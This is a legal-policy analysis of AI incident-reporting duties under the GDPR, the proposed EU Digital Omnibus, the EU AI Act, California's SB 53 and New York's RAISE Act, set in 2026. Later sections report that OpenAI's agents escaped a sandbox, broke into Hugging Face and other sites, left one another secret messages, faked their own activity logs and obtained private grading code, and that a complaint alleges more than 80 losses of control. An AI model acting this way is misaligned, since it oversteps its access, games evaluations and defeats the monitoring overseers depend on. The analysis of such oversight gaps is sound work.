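A more serious objection is that publication could reduce reporting. A developer that expected publicity would have more reason to decide that a breach wasn't risky enough to notify. Companies do send notices to the American registers, but this is only limited evidence against the objection. In California, companies must write to the people affected anyway, so the register reveals little that hundreds of residents haven't already read. Under the GDPR, companies have to disclose most of the breaches they notify only to the authority,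 so publication would harm them much more.

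## Would the EU's proposed reform let more AI incidents go unreported?

The reform would probably let more incidents go unreported, though mostly leaks of moderate seriousness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify an authority of a personal-data breach only if it is likely to put people at high risk. OpenAI rated the risk from the March 2023 ChatGPT leak as low, so under that rule it could have decided not to notify any regulator in the EU.

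The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It is not yet law, so the current duty still applies.

### What would change in Article 33

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a summary of the Commission's proposal, describes four changes that affect breach notification:

- A company would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, the level at which it must already tell the people affected.
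- It would have 96 hours instead of 72.
- It would fill in the same form everywhere in the EU.
- It would file the report at a single entry point, which would pass it on to every authority entitled to it under the various EU laws on incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run this portal.

The longer deadline matters least of the proposed changes. Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case, quoted in *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (Hitchcock, 2026), says companies will still send a rough report first and the details later, because they know little in the first few days.

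The higher threshold matters most, partly because it changes what a company does when it is unsure. At present, a company that can't tell who read its users' conversations has to notify, because it can't show that a risk is unlikely. Under the new wording, it could decide not to notify because a high risk was possible but not likely.

Companies' discretion in such decisions would depend on guidance that doesn't exist yet. The Council of the EU's draft of 22 June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the EDPB to publish one list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to cause a high risk and another of circumstances in which it isn't. If the first list included chatbot conversations shown to strangers, AI developers would still have to report many leaks.

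The EDPB would also write the common form. If it included fields for the cause of the breach and the company's line of business, it would fill two gaps in today's notifications and statistics, at least for the breaches that companies still had to report.

### Where the proposal stands

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, nearly agreed on its position in June 2026. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

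The October text keeps the Commission's 96-hour deadline and also changes which breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The June draft used the Commission's threshold, which requires companies to report a breach only if it is likely to pose a high risk. If the October text also uses that threshold, Parliament is the only one of the three institutions that could still insist on the current one.

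The Council rejected the single EU portal. It wants a national entry point in each country and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Parliament has not settled its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that an earlier draft would have strengthened privacy protections and dropped some measures meant to ease GDPR compliance. Members of Parliament have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's website *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl reports that Parliament should have a position in February 2027 and can negotiate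 with the Council only then. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

### The case for fewer reports

More than half of the breaches reported to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in 2025 carried low or no identifiable risk, and many were misdirected letters or emails. If officials spent less time on these reports, they would have more time for a leak at a chatbot company.

Companies also complain about having to report the same incident several times. Since 11 September 2026, a single incident at a medical software company has been able to start reporting deadlines under four EU laws at once, Chatzitheodorou writes in *Four clocks, one incident*. The Commission expects the ENISA portal to cut the reporting effort by about half for many organisations, according to Mondaq's *Europe's digital rulebook is being rewritten*. Hickman expects a smaller reduction because some reporting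 duties would remain outside the portal.

The best evidence for the higher threshold is that regulators support it. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package. They opposed its new definition of personal data but supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline for breaches, according to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Authorities would be unlikely to give up these reports if they found them very useful. But their job is to protect personal data, so their support is weak evidence about whether the reports could help anyone understand failures at AI developers.

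### What authorities would no longer see

Rudl reports that civil-society groups, trade unions and consumer organisations have attacked the Omnibus as the biggest step backwards for digital rights. Their criticism is of the whole package, while the main objection to the breach rules is about who checks a company's judgement.

Today, if a company reports a breach but decides not to warn its users, the authority can overrule that decision. If the duties to notify the authority and to warn users began at the same level of risk, a company that decided against warning its users would normally have no duty to notify the authority either. The authority could still overrule such decisions but would seldom learn of them.

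The Dublin education board long refused to tell student grant applicants about a breach, but it did notify the authority. Under the proposed rule, an organisation that rated such a breach below high risk could keep it from both the applicants and the authority.

Authorities could also miss patterns, such as the twelve breaches at the University of Limerick. Several small leaks can together reveal poor security even if none of them is a high risk, but an authority has to see them all to notice the pattern.

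Companies would still have to keep an internal register of every breach, because the June draft leaves Article 33(5) unchanged. The draft's preamble adds that the new threshold should not affect a company's duty to assess each breach individually and keep complete records. An authority that asks for the register could therefore still find a breach that the company should have reported.

That safeguard is weaker than notification because the authority has to ask first. It would work much better with regular inspections. The Irish authority's new checks on registers would matter more if the register were the only record of most breaches.

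### The March 2023 leak under both rules

Under the current rules, OpenAI had to report the leak despite its low rating. With the same rating, the proposed rules would have let it record the leak in its register and tell no authority unless asked.

Italy's Garante disagreed with the rating in its charges, where it treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission of high risk. If that view had prevailed, the new Article 33 would have required OpenAI to notify, and the Garante could still have charged it with failing to do so. But the Garante had dropped the argument by its final decision, and it described the exposed data as ordinary when it set the fine. On those findings, it would have struggled to show a likely high risk, and the 320,000-euro part of the fine would probably have had no basis.

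The Garante could have made a better argument from the chat titles, which can reveal sensitive data, such as health data, whose exposure the EDPB considers likely to cause damage. The payment details alone probably didn't create a high risk. With the titles included, an authority could reasonably have decided either way, but OpenAI would have decided first and might have been the only one to decide.

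The reform could also make companies more reluctant to warn people. If the duties to notify the authority and to tell affected people began at the same level of risk, a regulator could cite a voluntary email to users as evidence that the company should have notified the authority too.

The higher threshold would have changed little for the public in March 2023, because users' screenshots had already revealed the leak and the notification to Ireland stayed secret. The Irish authority would have lost the most, since it might not have received OpenAI's count of affected people in each EU country.

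Counting from the first user's message, the extra day would have moved the deadline to 96 hours, on the afternoon of 24 March, the day OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI could have argued that it had an EU establishment before the deadline passed. The Garante would presumably have answered, as it did in the real case, that an establishment has to be more than paperwork.

### Which other AI incidents would drop out

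No authority has ruled on most of these cases, so the answers are estimates.

| Incident | Notify an authority now? | Notify if only a likely high risk counts? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open database, 2025 | Probably, unless records show that only Wiz got in | Probably, with the same exception |
| Theft of OpenAI users' details from Mixpanel, 2025 | Probably, if it affected people in the EU | Probably not, since the thief got mainly names, email addresses and account information |
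| ChatGPT users' images posted by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Probably, if they showed or concerned identifiable people | Only if the images were sensitive |
| A hacker reads an internal forum used by a developer's staff in Dublin | Possibly | Probably not |
| Theft of the weights of a model trained on public text | Arguable | Very unlikely |
| Hidden instructions make an assistant send a user's medical files to a stranger | Yes | Yes |

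The reform would no longer require notification of several cases that outsiders could hardly discover, such as the Mixpanel theft. If the law influenced OpenAI's decision to announce that theft, the higher threshold would probably remove that influence.

Developers would be even less likely to report stolen model weights to a privacy regulator. A developer could concede that the model held personal data but say that a thief was unlikely to do much harm with a few memorised addresses. The June draft would make it harder to claim that a stolen model held no personal data, because it recognises that a model can contain sensitive data it has memorised and would require developers to protect such data from disclosure if they can't remove them.

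The Commission's original proposal could have let more incidents go unreported. Under it, information would not be personal data for a company that can't identify the person concerned, even if someone who receives it later can. OpenAI says it can't trace the images its agents posted to the users who uploaded them. It might have argued that images without a recognisable person were not personal data for the company, so posting them was not a personal-data breach, even if a user's friends could tell whose they were.

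The Council dropped that definition. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights group EDRi welcomed the definition's removal from an early draft. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

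### Would a single entry point have told Italy?

The portal might have got OpenAI's report to the Garante if the reporting threshold had stayed the same. If the portal had asked OpenAI how many people were affected in each country and forwarded the report to every country listed, the Garante would have received it without OpenAI having to work out which authorities were competent.

A portal where OpenAI had to name its authority would have led to the same mistake, because OpenAI would presumably have named Ireland's. The June draft doesn't by itself settle which authority to notify, because it still requires the company to notify "the supervisory authority competent in accordance with Article 55 and Article 56", the same articles that OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about.

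The Council's national entry points seem less likely to have helped, because OpenAI would probably have used the Irish one and Italy would again have depended on Ireland to pass the report on. The October position includes provisions on cross-border notification, according to White. These could close the gap if they require one country to forward reports to the others. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a compromise text under which ENISA would only write guidelines on harmonising notifications. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Denmark told the other governments that it would have preferred "a stronger simplification mandate".

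If the higher threshold had also applied and OpenAI had relied on its own rating, OpenAI would have had no report to file, so Italy would have learned nothing through either kind of entry point.

A central portal would make more difference to DeepSeek than to OpenAI, because DeepSeek currently has no lead authority and may have to notify thirty regulators about a single leak. Sending one report in one language would be much easier, which might make a company that European regulators can hardly inspect more willing to report. With national entry points, DeepSeek could still have to send nearly as many reports as it does now.

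## Do newer AI laws cover what privacy law misses?

Newer AI laws cover part of what privacy law misses. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents even if no personal data leaked. But most of these duties apply only after someone has been hurt or something badly damaged, and they bind only the developers of very large models or, in the EU, the makers of certain high-risk products. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official said the state's new law did not require a report.

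### The EU's duty for the most capable models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A model has systemic risk if it is so capable or so widely used that it could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

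An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the harms in the Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the GDPR, this definition doesn't require a breach of security. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a heart drug and the user dies, the developer may have to report the incident, although the GDPR would not require a notification.

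It is unclear how bad the harm must be. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes Article 55.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories must report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, update their reports, and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so its only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay".

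The AI Office can't freely publish what it receives, because Article 55 puts the information under the Act's confidentiality rules. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The postponed duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker says providers will have between two and fifteen days to report, depending on severity.

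This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, and some online copies of the Act still give that date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company that sells hiring software therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so the duty won't cover most chatbot incidents even after it starts.

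### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
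- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without real supervision.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

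SB 53 covers stolen model weights and loss of control only when they result in death or injury, a requirement that was added late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

The developer has 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which both developers and members of the public can report incidents. The law requires even less detail than the GDPR. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

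New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's notice, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, compared with California's 15 days.

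| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not in practice; starts December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No | Set by each country |
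| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised yearly report from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No; starts January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymised yearly report from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

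Both American penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a very large model must also report, but faces no penalty under these provisions if it fails to.

### Five incidents under each law

Suppose a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin offers a very capable model in Europe and America and has signed the EU's code. It has five incidents. No court has ruled on cases like these, so several of the answers are estimates. The table has no column for Article 73 because it would not apply to any of the five incidents in December 2026.

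| Incident | GDPR | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, and New York from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website bug shows strangers users' conversations about their health | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Arguable | Arguable, though the code expects a report | No |
| An agent breaks into another company and reads its customer records | Yes, but normally the other company must notify | Arguable | Probably not |
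| A model under test hides its actions from the company's monitoring | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| An engineer finds an unlocked server before any stranger does | No | No | No |

The exposed conversations could count as a serious incident under Article 55 because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and a company that leaks health data through poor security infringes obligations meant to protect that right. But the incident must also involve an AI system, which weakens the argument, because in the ChatGPT leak of March 2023 the model worked normally and the software around it delivered answers to the wrong people. The argument would be stronger if the model repeated one user's conversation to another, though it is uncertain how the GDPR applies to that case.

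Whether the GDPR requires a report of the stolen weights depends on what the model has memorised. Theft alone isn't on the list of harms that must be reported under Article 55 of the AI Act. It could arguably count as serious harm to property, but the developer still has its own copy of the model. The code sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights, so a signatory would find it hard to justify not reporting. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that it owes no report until someone uses the weights to do damage.

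Reading customer records doesn't damage anything, so the strongest argument for reporting the agent's break-in under Article 55 is again that it violated people's data-protection rights. California would require a report only if the break-in injured someone or did damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the agent also deceived its developer.

Deception in a test is the only incident on the list that California's law was written to cover and the GDPR can't. Whether California's law covers a particular case depends on the purpose of the test. If the developer was checking whether the model would deceive its monitors, the law excludes the result. If the developer was testing something else, such as coding, it must still decide whether the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has a lot of discretion to decide that it doesn't. Article 55 probably doesn't apply, because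 deception that the developer catches in time has caused none of the listed harms.

### Did anyone report the 2026 intrusions?

California's SB 53 apparently doesn't cover the incidents that privacy law misses. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. According to the same article, the law didn't cover the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May.

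Snow was probably right about harm, since nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law's exclusion too broadly when it gives a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

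Some of what the agents did arguably belonged in the deception category. They left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation. The agents on OpenAI's own research computers also obtained private grading code. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to escape its control, and that the logs its monitors rely on were intact. Snow gave his view before METR published its findings in late August, and the office isn't known to have reconsidered.

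Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

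The European record is more mixed. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article on a training company's website. The report presumably concerned Hugging Face. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with OpenAI.

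Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer can therefore argue that a research model it never releases falls outside the Act. The code's commitments cover a model's whole life, including the time before release, but they help little with a model that never reaches the market.

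Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether they are could depend on which models are involved. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack alongside an unreleased prototype, so the AI Office has a stronger case for requiring a report than if the prototype had acted alone.

The AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August, has gone ahead regardless. By October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's intrusions, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 16 November it briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on AI incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

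No incident report filed under these laws is known to have become public. California's first yearly report is due from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals, which may be zero if companies have decided that none of their incidents met the reporting threshold.

### What California's lawsuit alleges about reporting

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state Attorney General's press release about the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

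The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the suit does not appear to be about a missing incident report. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws, but the complaint's opening pages contain no accusation that OpenAI missed a deadline.

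The complaint does accuse OpenAI of withholding information after the state asked for it. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

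The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that figure, and the complaint's opening doesn't explain what counted as a loss of control. If the figure is roughly right, OpenAI could lawfully have left most or all of those incidents unreported, because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the incident also fits one of the law's other categories. The state learned the figure by investigating, and it became public through the lawsuit.

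### What privacy law still adds

For leaks of user data, the GDPR is still much stronger than the newer AI laws. It requires notification when a leak puts people at risk, whereas the AI laws mostly require it only after harm has occurred. The GDPR also has no size threshold. If a three-person company runs a therapy chatbot on someone else's model and leaks its users' conversations, it must notify a data-protection authority, but neither Article 55 nor the American laws apply to it.

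Companies and regulators also have years of practice with the GDPR. A company lawyer who is unsure about a breach can look up the EDPB's worked examples, and every EU country has an authority whose staff handle notifications routinely. The AI Office has only begun to enforce Article 55, and experts still dispute which models the article covers. California's office has not yet published any figures.

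Fines differ even more. A developer with a turnover of 5 billion euros could face a fine of up to 100 million euros under the GDPR for hiding a breach, and up to 150 million under the AI Act for hiding a serious incident. California could fine it at most a million dollars for one unreported incident.

The AI laws do better than privacy law on failures that don't involve a breach of personal data. SB 53's most useful provisions may be the ones that apply even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish summaries of such assessments when they release a model. If a model due for release gives instructions for a nerve agent during testing, the published summary should therefore reflect that result in some form, though a short summary could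 understate its seriousness.

SB 53 also protects employees who handle safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. These employees may be the only people who know that a test went badly, and the GDPR gives them no comparable role.

### What neither kind of law covers

Some important incidents fall outside privacy law and the AI laws alike:

- **Stolen designs.** The theft from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 would probably still not count as a serious incident, because the hacker took ideas and nobody was hurt.
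- **Training mistakes.** OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning caused none of the harms that the AI laws list.
- **Break-ins by smaller models.** An agent doesn't need a record-breaking model to steal a password. If its model is below the size thresholds and the victim never notices, no one may have a duty to report.
- **Near misses.** All these laws leave out the unlocked server that an engineer finds in time.

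Near misses are probably the most serious omission. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the improvised message board that its staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face attack, because the board seemed harmless at the time. California's law encourages voluntary reports only for critical incidents involving models below its size threshold, so it doesn't even encourage developers to report a warning sign like this one.
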